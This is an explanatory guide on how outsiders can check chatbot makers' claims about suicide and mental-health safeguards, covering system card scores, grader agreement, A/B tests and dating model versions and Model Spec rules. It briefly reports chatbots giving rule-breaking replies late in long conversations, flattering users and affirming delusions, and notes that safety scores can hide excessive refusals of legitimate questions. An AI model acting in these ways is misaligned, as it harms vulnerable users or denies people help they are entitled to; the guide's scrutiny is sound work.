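# How outsiders can check AI companies' claims about mental-health safeguards

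## What chatbot makers say they have built to protect users in distress

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI for homework and recipes, and also to talk about their lives. Some of these people are hurting themselves, losing touch with reality or thinking of suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026, when OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work*, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If the share was the same, that would be about 1.35 million people.

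Chatbot makers say they have built safeguards for users in distress. A safeguard is any measure meant to protect users, whether trained into the model (the program that generates the replies) or built into the product around it. Companies describe their safeguards in blog posts, help pages and system cards, which are reports published with a model that describe its safety tests and protective measures. Outsiders who want to check these descriptions are at a disadvantage because the company holds much of the best evidence, which is in production traffic (the real conversations that users have with a deployed product).

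### The layers, and how much of each an outsider can see

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes "a stack of layered safeguards." The company published it on the day it was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. Other makers use much the same layers in different combinations.

Published rules of behaviour are the easiest safeguards to inspect, because anyone can read them and save a dated copy. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the section on users under 18 rules out romantic language, any encouragement of emotional dependence and any hint that the chatbot has feelings. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes its system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before every conversation on Claude.ai. Reading these texts doesn't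 show how closely the model follows them. OpenAI scores replies against more detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, but its October 2025 post only outlines them.

Training is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers, as judged partly from human feedback and partly from the company's own ideas about Claude's character. Outsiders can see the model's replies but not the training data or the rewards, and a good reply could equally have come from the system prompt. Testers can separate some of these effects by using the API, a programming interface that lets outsiders query a model without the consumer app and its added protections. The effects of training can also weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first and then, many messages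 later, give an answer that broke its own rules.

Classifiers are smaller models that scan messages or replies and flag some of them. Anthropic's classifier scans for possible suicidal thoughts and for fictional scenarios about suicide, and OpenAI has classifiers that block replies contrary to the model's safety training. Because real crises are rare, even an accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than correct flags, a problem OpenAI compares to testing for a rare disease. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 involves a real crisis, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it will find 99 of the 100 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one flag in a hundred is right. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more people. OpenAI has said that some content got past its blocks because the classifier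 underestimated how serious it was. Outsiders notice a classifier only when it has a visible effect, so they can't see the threshold, the flags that have no such effect, or the cases it misses.

OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to a model it considers safer. A user may notice a change of tone but would need the company's logs to establish which model wrote each reply. Because of this switching, testing one named model through the API may not show how ChatGPT would have replied to a user in distress.

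Crisis notices are the layer that users are most likely to see. Claude shows a banner offering helplines. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner comes from a separate detection system and, once shown, does not appear again for about two hours. A tester who ran two conversations on one account within an hour could easily mistake the missing banner in the second for a failure. OpenAI instead trained ChatGPT's model to write hotline referrals into its replies. An outsider can take a screenshot of either kind of notice, but only the company can count how often one fails to appear for people who needed it and how many people act on it.

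OpenAI estimates users' ages with a model that uses signals such as account age, hours of activity, conversation topics and the user's stated age. Anthropic requires users to affirm that they are 18 or over, and its classifiers flag anyone who mentions being younger. The company then reviews the account and disables it if the user is a minor. Outsiders can open accounts to test how the product treats them, but this doesn't let them find out what proportion of real 14-year-olds the system takes for adults.

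Any parent who links an account can see the parental controls, and so can testers who pose as a family. One such tool shows parents at most ten topics from the past seven days, according to Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. Figures for how many families have turned such tools on come from the companies.

Outsiders can see almost nothing of how human review works. As of August 2025, a small team at OpenAI read conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could ban accounts or contact the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. An outsider might see the result of a review, such as a ban, a phone call or an alert to a parent, but not how many reviewers there are, how long flagged conversations wait or how often reviewers decide wrongly.

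### Existence, operation, effectiveness

Three questions apply to each of these layers: did the company build the safeguard, was it running for these users at this time, and did it reduce harm or bad replies? A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. A parental alert from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is an example.

In July 2026, Meta announced in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) that it would notify parents when a teenager's chat with its assistant, Meta AI, suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. The alerts were available that month, but only to parents using Instagram's supervision tools, which 9to5Mac noted are opt-in, and at first only in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada.

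The safeguards a company offers also change over time. Meta brought its supervision tools to the separate Meta AI app in early October, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). Later that month it extended parental alerts to Facebook, according to Bell's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026). A lawyer asking about a conversation in August would need to know which safeguards were in place then.

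Much less information is available about how well these safeguards work. Meta said staff would check every flagged chat before sending an alert and would send one in doubtful cases, accepting some false alarms. It gave no figure for the conversations its system misses. Even that figure would not show whether the alerts help, since a parent may respond well or badly and a teenager who expects an alert may stop confiding in anyone.

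Safeguards can also fail in operation in less obvious ways. ChatGPT can send alerts to parents. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. Accounts with weeks of such history did produce alerts. The institute is part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media and takes some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it rates. OpenAI had promised notifications only "in limited high-risk situations", which is vague enough that both the promise and the test result can be accurate.

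### What five companies currently claim

OpenAI's main offering for young users is ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched on August 18, 2026. OpenAI automatically applies it to anyone whom its system estimates to be under 18 or who gives an age from 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for those accounts, rather than a separate app or model. OpenAI says it applies stronger protections by default on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexual content, and reminds teenagers to take breaks. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive safety notifications, now including some about eating disorders. The company has also added tests of under-18 protections to its system cards. For adults, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it would soon let users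 name a trusted contact to notify when they may need support.

Anthropic does not offer Claude.ai to minors, so its claims concern adults. It says users may see local helplines, chosen with the help of the directory service ThroughLine, and a short safety plan from the nonprofit Koko. It also says neither organisation receives users' conversations. In its published protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic says it has internal procedures for concerns raised by users or third parties, which weigh how specific and imminent the risk is.

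Google's latest general statement on Gemini is *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026), published in April 2026. It announced a redesigned "Help is available" panel and, for a potential suicide or self-harm crisis, a one-touch way to call, text or chat with a hotline. Once the hotline option appears, it stays on screen for the rest of the conversation. The statement also said that Google had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs, and that protections for minors are meant to stop Gemini from acting as a companion or claiming to be human.

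Besides the parental alerts, Meta says that Meta AI directs teenagers who mention suicide or self-harm to helplines and encourages them to talk to a trusted adult. More than 75 clinicians reviewed the chatbot's answers to hundreds of prompts. Parents can choose a stricter setting that makes it decline more topics. In July, Meta was still developing a way to contact emergency services when a user of any age seems at imminent risk. Meta reported making more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in the previous year, but those came from posts on its social networks, so they are not evidence about the chatbot.

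The safeguards at Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, are the hardest to determine. Fortune (2025) reported that the company announced in October 2025 that it would introduce age checks and, by November 25, end open-ended chats for users under 18. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists a safety centre, a parental insights tool, a separate experience for under-18s and a page of mental health resources. The company then filed for bankruptcy. On October 12, it told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the service was still running and linked to support resources. On December 2, it named the winning bidder for the consumer platform, and its chief executive said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards. That statement is about the new owner's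 future conduct, so every safeguard listed will need checking again after the takeover.

### Why the company's word does not settle it

A company that reports on its own safeguard usually chooses the test, the grader and which results to publish. Each choice can change the score a lot without anyone lying. In December 2025, Anthropic published several results for how one model, Claude Opus 4.5, handled suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried a clear risk. It also did so in 86% of multi-turn scenarios and in 91% of real conversations that it took over from older models, which had sometimes handled them badly. A less forthcoming company could have published only the first figure. Anthropic also ran these tests without the Claude.ai system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly, so the scores do not exactly reflect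 how the product behaves.

Companies often score a chatbot's replies with an automated grader, a language model that applies a written rule, and they write the rule themselves. OpenAI claimed 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies, judged by its own taxonomies. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable.

Companies have an interest in how their safeguards are judged. Child-safety experts want OpenAI to prove that it can be trusted before products like ChatGPT for Teens are accepted, according to *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026). In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued the company, alleging among other things that it had misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that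 no system could be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Company statements still have some value, and those that go against the company's own interest, such as OpenAI's remarks about long conversations, deserve a good deal of credit.

Privacy is the companies' most serious reason for withholding data. When Character.AI put its user data up for sale in bankruptcy, 42 state attorneys general moved to block the deal. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, by their count, the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI had told users in October that its privacy policy still protected their information. People who confide in a chatbot would also have reason to object if their words went to a researcher,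 even for a good purpose.

A second reason is misuse, since someone who knew exactly which phrases trigger a classifier could write around them. The third is trade secrets, because training data and detection methods cost money to develop and competitors would want them. All three arguments are strongest for raw conversations and the inner workings of a filter, and much weaker for the date a company switched on an alert, the share of teenage accounts with a linked parent, or the number of alerts sent in a month. Such figures would answer much of the question of whether the safeguards are operating, without identifying anyone.

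## Reading a system card and turning its claims into testable questions

A company's claim about a safeguard often comes down to one number, which means little until the reader knows what it counts. Seven questions usually bring that out, and they work on a blog post or a press statement as well as on a system card:

1. Which model version did the company test, and did it test the model alone or the whole product?
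2. Which users does the claim cover?
3. Which behaviour counts as a failure?
4. Which conversations were in the test, and how did the company choose them?
5. Who or what graded the replies?
6. What does the company compare the result with?
7. Could an outsider repeat the test?

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is good to practise on because it is only three pages long and some of its scores are striking. On the mental health test, the score for ChatGPT's default model rose from 0.273 to 0.926, where 1 is perfect. Its score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance, and from 0.874 to 0.933 on self-harm intent. OpenAI published the addendum on October 27, 2025, together with the blog post that contains the 0.15% estimate.

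### What the October 2025 scores measure

The addendum compares the August 15 version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, with the version OpenAI deployed on October 3. It has no scores for GPT-5 Thinking, a related model that reasons for longer before it replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published about two weeks later, reports a score of 0.466 for GPT-5 Thinking on the mental health test. To apply the 0.926 score to a conversation from that autumn, an outsider first has to find out which model wrote the replies. OpenAI also did not state in October whether its classifiers and other product-level protections were on during the tests.

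OpenAI did not break the scores down by age, language or country, and it did not publish any for users under 18 until August 2026.

The behaviour measured is narrower than the labels suggest. "Mental health" here means conversations in which the user may be experiencing isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. Suicide comes under two separate headings, one for self-harm intent and one for self-harm instructions. A reply passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows, a standard the company calls "not_unsafe", so a cold or useless reply could pass. In the blog post, OpenAI described what appear to be the same mental health scores (27% and 92%) as compliance with its "desired behaviors", which sounds like a higher bar. Both descriptions can be true only if the policy and the desired behaviour are much the same, and an outsider would want to see the grading rule before assuming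 so.

OpenAI built each of the new tests from more than 1,000 difficult conversations, around cases that its existing models were handling badly. This is a sensible way to check whether a new model has stopped making old mistakes, but it is much less likely to find mistakes that only the new model makes, so the comparison favours the newer version. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

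An automated grader scored the replies. OpenAI uses the same taxonomies to teach the model and to track how well it does. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model has learned OpenAI's rules, and weaker evidence that the rules are right.

The mental health and emotional reliance tests did not exist when the August model launched, so OpenAI produced the August scores later by running the old model through them. This was legitimate, and running both versions through one test with one grader is the fairest comparison available. But nobody outside the company could have known in August that ChatGPT's default model would fail almost three-quarters of a test for conversations about delusions and mania. OpenAI also chose the test after it knew what the problems were.

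An outsider also could not repeat any of this testing, because the addendum does not include the test conversations, the policy text or the instructions to the grader. A researcher could write a new test of the same behaviours, and a very different result would be worth reporting, but it would not show that the reported 0.926 was wrong.

### Scores, failure rates and the headline figure

Subtracting a score from 1 gives the failure rate, which makes improvements between high scores easier to see. When a score rises from 0.874 to 0.933, the failure rate falls from 12.6% to 6.7%, so it nearly halves. The relative cut is the drop divided by the starting rate. For mental health, the rate fell from 72.7% to 7.4%. That is a drop of 65.3 points, or a relative cut of about 90%.

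OpenAI's headline was a reduction of 65% to 80%. The blog post also gives results from clinicians, and the three sets of figures look like this:

| Area | Failures on the hard test (automated grader) | Cut estimated in production traffic | Cut found by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% to 7.4%, a cut of 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% to 2.4%, a cut of 95% | about 80% | 42% |
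| Self-harm | intent: 12.6% to 6.7%, a cut of 47%; instructions: 19.5% to 11.0%, a cut of 44% | 65% | 52% |
| Older model in the comparison | GPT-5, August 15 | GPT-5, August 15 | GPT-4o |

These columns measure different things, so their figures can differ without contradicting each other. The hard test uses conversations picked because models tended to fail them. The production figures come from real conversations that OpenAI's systems identified as sensitive. In those figures, a reply counts as bad if it does "not fully comply" with the taxonomies, so even a reply with a minor flaw could count.

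OpenAI did not publish the rates behind its production figures, so a 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. It also credited the self-harm cut to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together, so the 65% can't be attributed to training alone. The blog post includes another self-harm score, a rise from 77% to 91% compliant, which is a 61% cut in non-compliant replies and matches no row in the addendum. A reader looking only at self-harm therefore finds cuts of 44%, 47%, 52%, 61% and 65% in documents published on the same day.

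The clinicians' column is the most independent of the three, though the clinicians were working for OpenAI's project. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies: 677 on mental health, 630 on self-harm and suicide, and 507 on emotional reliance. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. Because both the grader and the comparison model differ, the gap between 39% and 90% doesn't prove that the automated grader was too generous. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to publish clinicians' grades for the August version or automated scores for GPT-4o on the same conversations. OpenAI also didn't report what share of replies the clinicians disliked, or whether the clinicians knew which model had written each one.

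How often the clinicians agreed also matters, and some of their 71% to 77% agreement would happen by chance. Suppose two clinicians each approve 70% of replies at random. They will both approve 49% and both reject 9%, so they will agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, 74% agreement gives a kappa of (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.38. That is "fair" on the usual scale, and OpenAI uses the same word. With this much disagreement, a difference of a few points between two models could depend on who was grading, though it doesn't rule out a 39% to 52% improvement.

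### The same models, scored again two weeks later

Outsiders have an unusual chance to check the October figures because the GPT-5.1 card from November 12, 2025 includes new scores for the same two versions of GPT-5 Instant.

| Test | August 15 version: October score, November score | October 3 version: October score, November score |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273, 0.251 | 0.926, 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507, 0.688 | 0.976, 0.986 |
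| Self-harm, intent | 0.874, 0.893 | 0.933, 0.893 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805, 0.858 | 0.890, 0.943 |

The November card still shows the big improvement on mental health, but it shows no improvement on self-harm intent, where both versions score 0.893. The October addendum had shown failures on self-harm intent falling by almost half. The August version's emotional reliance score also rose a great deal, although the model was supposed to be the same one. OpenAI did not explain these changes in the November card. Most likely, it changed the test set or the grader, as it had said it might for the new tests. An outsider should treat the October claim about self-harm intent as unconfirmed and be more confident about the one on delusions and mania.

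Failure rates can also help readers check how a company describes a change in scores. From its predecessor to GPT-5.1 Instant, scores fell from 0.944 to 0.883 on mental health and from 0.986 to 0.945 on emotional reliance. OpenAI called each drop a "slight regression". But the failure rate doubled on mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and almost quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%.

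Results for real users may have been different. The November card helps here because it reports both offline evaluations and online measurements. An offline evaluation tests a model on a fixed set of prompts or conversations outside the live product. OpenAI describes its own as close to a "worst case" because most of the conversations are very long and already contain bad replies from past models, which the tested model has to recover from. An online measurement uses data from the live product. Before launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to some users and the old one to others, and compared how often each gave undesired replies.

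The two methods gave different results on mental health. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than its predecessor offline and slightly better online, though OpenAI had low statistical confidence in the online result. Instant seemed to do worse on emotional reliance both offline and online. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse on emotional reliance offline and better online, with high confidence in the online result. The online results for self-harm and suicide were neutral for Instant and better for Thinking, both with low confidence.

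Confidence is low because sensitive conversations are rare. Suppose each half of an A/B test has a million conversations, of which 500 are sensitive, and one sensitive conversation in a hundred gets a bad reply. Each version would then produce about five bad replies. If one produced five and the other eight, the 60% difference could easily be luck. Offline tests avoid this problem by using only hard cases, but they don't show how often such cases occur. Stamatis and Hull (2026) object that most published safety tests in this area are small and simulated, with an "unknown relationship" to the language of real users. Stamatis works for Slingshot AI, which makes a competing mental health chatbot, but OpenAI's own caveats support the objection.

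Both online and offline results are worth asking for, because an online experiment may be too small to detect a problem and a company may have tuned its model to an offline test. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI described the online results in words, without rates or margins of error, so outsiders can't judge how small the experiments were.

### Why nobody can multiply 0.15% by a failure rate

Multiplying the two best-known figures gives an unreliable estimate of how many people get a harmful reply from ChatGPT each week. If the 0.15% stands for 1.35 million people, and the October model fails 6.7% of the time on self-harm intent, the total is about 90,000. With the 9% failure rate from the blog post it is about 120,000, and with the November score for the same model it is about 145,000. The total changes by more than half depending on which OpenAI test the writer picks, which suggests that something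 is wrong with the calculation.

The 0.15% is a share of users active in a given week, while the failure rate is a share of replies in a set of conversations chosen to be hard. The average conversation among the 1.35 million is probably easier, which would make 90,000 too high. But a person in crisis may get dozens of replies, each of which could go wrong, and that would make 90,000 too low. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which effect is larger.

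The 0.15% is an estimate by a detection system that raises false alarms and misses people. It refers to conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported this as "0.15 percent of users express suicidal intent", which presents a possible sign as a fact. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. This third kind of percentage counts messages and uses a broader definition, so it doesn't fit into the calculation either. Adding up the weekly figures doesn't give a yearly total, because many of the same people will appear in more than one week.

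The number of bad replies doesn't measure how many people were harmed, because a reply that breaks the rules may not affect the reader, and one that passes may still leave someone worse off. A defensible count of bad replies would need a random sample of real conversations, graded under a published rule, with separate figures for users and for replies. A count of people harmed would also need some way to learn what happened to them afterwards.

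### "Prove it"

The day after the addendum came out, Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, published an opinion essay in the *New York Times*, "I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don't Trust Its Claims About 'Erotica.'" Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would relax some restrictions for adults. Adler replied, "Prove it." He credited OpenAI with publishing how common these conversations were, but objected that it gave no figures for earlier months, so readers could not tell whether things were getting better. He wanted regular reports like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish on other matters.

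OpenAI had explained in the blog post that, because these conversations are so rare, small changes in method can move the figures a lot. It said that its estimates could change "materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed, and that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones.

Those problems make it hard to maintain one unbroken series, but they are a weaker argument for publishing no series at all. When OpenAI had a new test in October, it also ran the August model through it and published both results. It could do something similar with prevalence by keeping a sample of older conversations, applying each new method to it and publishing the revised figure beside the old one. Economic statisticians do this routinely. Privacy is a more likely obstacle, because the company would have to store sensitive conversations for longer, and it could reasonably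 object to that. Adler seems right on the main point. The October documents support the claim that the new model did better than the August one on OpenAI's tests, but not the much stronger claim that serious mental health problems had been dealt with.

### Whether anyone can follow the trend into 2026

By the time OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) in May 2026, it had added mental health tests in which a program simulates a user in difficulty and adapts its messages to the model's replies. These tests grade every reply and report the share that break no rule, whereas the older tests graded only the last reply in a fixed conversation.

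The change makes scores look higher. If a model passes on 98% of its replies, each conversation has 20 replies, and failures occur at random, about a third of conversations will contain at least one failure. A mental health score of 0.98 in 2026 and one of 0.926 in October 2025 therefore measure different things, and a chart joining them with a line would be wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT's models, drops much of the earlier layout. Its table of fixed tests has no row for mental health or emotional reliance in adults, which the card now reports only from tests with simulated users. A single row, "self-harm (standard)", replaces the October addendum's separate rows for intent and instructions. OpenAI ran these tests without its product-level safeguards, and used the models' lowest reasoning settings to match how most people use them.

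On that card's simulated self-harm test, the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, against 0.967 for the model it replaced, so the share of replies that broke the rules tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI reported that the decline was statistically significant, but said online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies. It promised to look into the disparity. The card doesn't give the size of those experiments or the rates they found, so outsiders can't tell whether the experiments would have detected a problem this large.

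The same card gives the first scores for users under 18. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm and 0.808 on eating disorders, up from 0.635 on eating disorders for the previous model. OpenAI wrote that it had observed no statistically significant differences from the earlier models. By the usual 5% standard, the eating disorder increase would be significant with two independent samples of more than about 50 conversations each. Either the test was very small or OpenAI's statement was careless. The card gives no sample sizes, so it is worth asking the company how many conversations it tested for each model.

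In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) renamed the main measure "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three simulated-user tests and in all six under-18 categories, which it tested with the protections for minors in place. It added conversations that reveal a user's intent to self-harm only when read as a whole. OpenAI also tested these with "safety context", a product-level safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. For the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the differences from their predecessors on the simulated-user tests were not statistically significant.

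The Astra card repeats a warning from August that readers should generally not compare new scores with those from earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. Readers can therefore follow a trend within one card, where OpenAI has run several model versions through the same test, but seldom from one card to the next. Readers can test whether two cards are comparable by finding a version that appears in both and checking whether its score moved. If it did, the test or the model changed in between, and the two sets of figures should not be compared.

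OpenAI has since made at least one kind of measurement easier for outsiders to repeat. In September it released an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). The benchmark covers the whole range of conversations, including everyday stress and difficult relationships, so a high score would not show that a model is safe in a crisis. Public tests also lose value as companies tune their models to them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 26, 2026) both list the benchmark beside the simulated-user tests. If OpenAI keeps the benchmark unchanged, its scores could become the first series that outsiders can follow and check.

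Anthropic's cards present a different difficulty because the model and the product can get different results. Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and wrote that updates to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them. Results for Mythos 5.1 were mixed compared with Mythos 5, and Anthropic again found that the system prompt improved how the model handled harm on Claude.ai. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the regressions, but the fix would not reach another company's app that uses Claude through the API unless its developer wrote a similar prompt. Transluce, a research organisation that tested 77 model variants in 2026, got special access from three AI companies to study this gap between APIs and apps.

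Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing, though its replies in some harm-reduction contexts were longer and more detailed than is desirable. Comparing each model only with the previous one makes it hard to track changes over time. Five releases could each score one point lower than the one before, with every difference too small to be significant. The fifth would then be five points below the original model, though no system card had reported a decline. Outsiders can ask companies to include the same old version as a fixed reference in every new card.

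Anthropic also tests single messages in three groups: clear risk, harmless requests such as questions about suicide prevention research, and ambiguous cases. A model that refused everything would do very well on the first group and badly on the second, so a table of safety scores can hide excessive refusals. Any claim that a chatbot has become safer about self-harm should come with a figure for how often it refuses people who had a good reason to ask.

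### Writing the question down

An outsider can use the seven answers to restate a company's claim precisely enough that it could be shown to be false. OpenAI claimed in October that it had reduced "responses that fall short of our desired behavior by 65-80%". An outsider could ask how many replies the company graded from real conversations flagged for signs of psychosis or mania in the two weeks before and after October 3, 2025, what share fell short in each period, what the margin of error was, and which other safeguards changed in those weeks. A regulator could demand the answers, and a journalist could at least report that the company refused to give them.

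A researcher without access to the logs has to ask a narrower question. For example, in 200 long conversations with a simulated user who describes a delusional belief, does the October 3 version affirm the belief less often than the August 15 version? Two clinicians who don't know which version wrote which reply would judge the responses. If the true failure rate is 7%, a sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, which is easily enough to distinguish 7% from 73% but far too imprecise to distinguish it from 5%. The test requires both versions to still be available, and the researcher should write down beforehand what result would count against the claim.

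## Finding out which rules and model versions were in force on a given date

The label "GPT-4o" on a ChatGPT transcript from late April 2025 doesn't identify which version of the model produced the replies. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o since adding it to ChatGPT in May 2024, all under the same name. To judge a reply, an outsider needs to know which version produced it, which rules the company had published by then, and which other protections were running. OpenAI doesn't publish all of this in one place, so outsiders have to put it together from several kinds of record.

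| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Release note | The company announced a change and gave it a date | Whether a particular user had the change that day, and what the company left out |
| Archived policy page | The wording on the day of the copy | When the wording changed between two copies |
| Dated version of behaviour rules | What the company said it wanted the model to do | Whether the model did it |
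| App version history and screenshots | Which notices and settings a user could see | Changes on the company's servers, which need no new app version |
| API model name | Which model a developer asked for | Which model the consumer app was using |
| Saved reply with a timestamp | What one account received at one moment | How common such replies were and, often, which model wrote this one |

### Putting the record together

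Release notes are the best place to start. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes to ChatGPT's models by date, but the date often marks only the start of a gradual rollout. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026, it left out free users and warned that availability might vary among paying users. Some people also get a model early as part of an A/B test.

Two people can have different models under the same name on the same day. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users, Go subscribers and people who had not signed in. On the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, the change affected only the model that ChatGPT can switch to when a user reaches the message limit. A researcher therefore needs to record the account's plan as well as the date.

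A release note's date is not always the date it became public. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of the notes, also records when the service first detected each one. It detected the GPT-6 note on October 29, the date OpenAI had given it. It did not detect another note with that date, about changes to the Model Spec, until November 6. Either OpenAI posted that note late under an earlier date, or Releasebot missed it for a week. It is impossible to tell which without a copy of the page from the days in between.

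It helps to save copies of important pages regularly, before any dispute begins. Researchers can ask the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to store a page, which gives the copy a date from someone with no stake in the matter. For files researchers store themselves, they can compute a hash, a string of characters that changes if even one letter of the file changes. The hash doesn't prove when the file was made, so it is worth sending to a third party the same day.

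ConductAtlas (2026) publishes records of this kind, with a time and a hash for each version. It has versions of OpenAI's safety page from June 2 and August 19, 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI replaced a September 2025 item on parental controls in the featured resources with newer material. This shows that OpenAI changed what it was promoting, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI removed the controls.

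Researchers can sometimes test an old model through the API after it has been removed from the consumer app. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 and GPT-5.5 on October 14, but kept both available to developers. OpenAI's *Changelog* for the API gives dates and exact model names. Some of these names end in "latest", which suggests that OpenAI can later point them at a newer model, so a researcher should record the most specific name available. API tests still lack the consumer app's added protections.

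Reopening an old conversation in the app is an unreliable way to test an old model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, it moved existing GPT-5.1 conversations to newer models. Someone who reopens one to reproduce a bad reply will get an answer from a newer model, below the messages GPT-5.1 wrote.

For new conversations, the tester can avoid most of these problems by saving the whole exchange and recording the time and time zone, the country, the account's stated age and plan, the app version and the model selected. The record should also include the memory setting, because OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made flattery worse. A screenshot of one shocking reply proves little without these details.

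### OpenAI's published rules on self-harm since 2024

OpenAI's Model Spec is unusually easy to trace because OpenAI archives released versions on the code-sharing site GitHub. The archive begins with the second version, from February 12, 2025, so readers have to find the first elsewhere. It is a better guide than the company's blog, because OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would not write a post for every update.

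OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec on May 8, 2024, with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). That version contained a one-sentence ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm. Under separate guidance, the model was supposed to let users feel heard, offer crisis resources where appropriate, and not change the subject or quit the conversation. OpenAI later said it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions. Outsiders can't use the Model Spec to confirm that, because it did not exist then.

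In the February 12, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the ban on encouraging self-harm had its own heading and the highest level of authority. OpenAI added that the model should tell users they are not alone and always advise those in imminent danger to seek immediate help. The instruction never to quit the conversation stayed, but at a lower level that developers and users could override. A company building an app on an OpenAI model could therefore tell it to end such conversations, but not to encourage self-harm. Harrison Dupré reported that Adam Raine's family alleges OpenAI relaxed its self-harm rules through changes to the Model Spec.

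In September 2025, OpenAI renamed the top level "root" and placed it above the company's own system messages, which previously had equal authority. From then on, no instruction in a conversation could override the ban, even one from OpenAI.

The biggest expansion came in OpenAI's version of October 27, 2025. The self-harm rule opens with the same words as in February, but its heading now also covers delusions and mania. The model should acknowledge users' feelings without affirming unfounded beliefs that might cause distress. A new section, also at root level, bars the model from any relationship that undermines a user's ties to other people.

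The October version also has a paragraph telling the model to respond just as protectively when the user hasn't mentioned suicide but the context strongly suggests danger. The February version lacks this paragraph, and OpenAI's release notes for September and October don't mention it. A reader would have to compare the archived versions in between to find out when it was added. The date could matter a great deal in a case about someone who only hinted at suicide in the summer of 2025.

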